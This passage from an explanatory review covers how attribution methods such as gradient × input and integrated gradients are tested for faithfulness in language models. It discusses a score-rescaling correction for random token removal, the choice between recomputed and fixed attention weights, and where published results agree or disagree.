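Some tests avoid sharp cut-offs by removing tokens at random, with each token's score as its chance of staying. A token scored 0.9 stays in about nine out of ten runs. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text, which can improve its result whether or not it picks the right tokens.

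An existing test on film reviews had this problem. Gradient × input kept an average of 19 words and integrated gradients 18, but random scores kept 80. On the part of the test that rewards keeping important words, random scores appeared to beat both methods, with 0.132 against 0.086 for gradient × input and 0.089 for integrated gradients.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the new scores have a fixed average. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 have an average of 0.25. Raised to the power 0.44, they become 0.74, 0.49 and 0.27, with an average of 0.5. The scores keep their order, and we can compare them fairly with those of another method that also average 0.5. Repeating the test for averages from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and the area under it is the result.

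With this correction, gradient × input was well ahead of random scores at choosing which words to keep, by 0.504 to 0.427 on one of the two models and 0.467 to 0.365 on the other. It ranked among the top three of nine methods on both. At choosing which words to remove, it beat random scores on one model, by 0.878 to 0.779, but did slightly worse on the other, at 0.493 against 0.499. So a method can be good at finding enough evidence for an answer without finding all of it, as with the rankings of spots on the scan. Averages over datasets can also mislead. On the model with the higher removal results, most datasets gave values below 0.8, but one gave about 2 and largely determines the order of the averages.

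Most methods beat random scores only when at least half the text remained. Huang and Chan say it is unclear whether this is because the models need the surrounding words to do the task at all or because the methods rank the top words badly. The first possibility is a form of the old objection to removal, since no ranking of a text's words can score well if the text is too damaged for the model to use.

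Huang and Chan also distinguish between recomputing the attention weights after the removal and keeping them at their original values. The recomputed version includes a word's effect on the attention weights. The fixed version leaves this effect out, as a detached Jacobian does, so it should suit methods that freeze attention. A developer who wants to know what would happen if a user left out a word needs the recomputed version.

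### Which results recur

Methods with a backward pass adapted to transformers beat ordinary derivatives in both 2026 studies that included such methods. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, which makes the finding more convincing, though one of them introduced the method it tested. The algebra also explains the result, since ordinary derivatives through normalisation and gates can cancel or change sign.

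The studies disagree about integrated gradients. It was usually equal to or worse than gradient × input in the tests by Liu and colleagues, better in those by Jantsch and colleagues, and about the same in the corrected test. In the tumour classifier, the two methods selected almost equally influential genes. The extra computation therefore doesn't reliably improve predictions, at least with a baseline of zeros.

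The value of multiplying by the input depends on the data. For genes, it turned a useless ranking into a good one. For language models, it made little difference to Huang and Chan's results and helped in half of Liu and colleagues' settings. In the Llama-3.1 8B tests, it helped greatly on questions but hurt slightly on facts. One likely reason is that a few genes are thousands of times more active than others, while token embeddings are more similar in length. If all embeddings had the same length, multiplying the length of the gradient by the length of the embedding wouldn't change the ranking. The dot product would still depend on the angle between the gradient and the embedding, so results for the norm are little evidence of how well the signed score would do.
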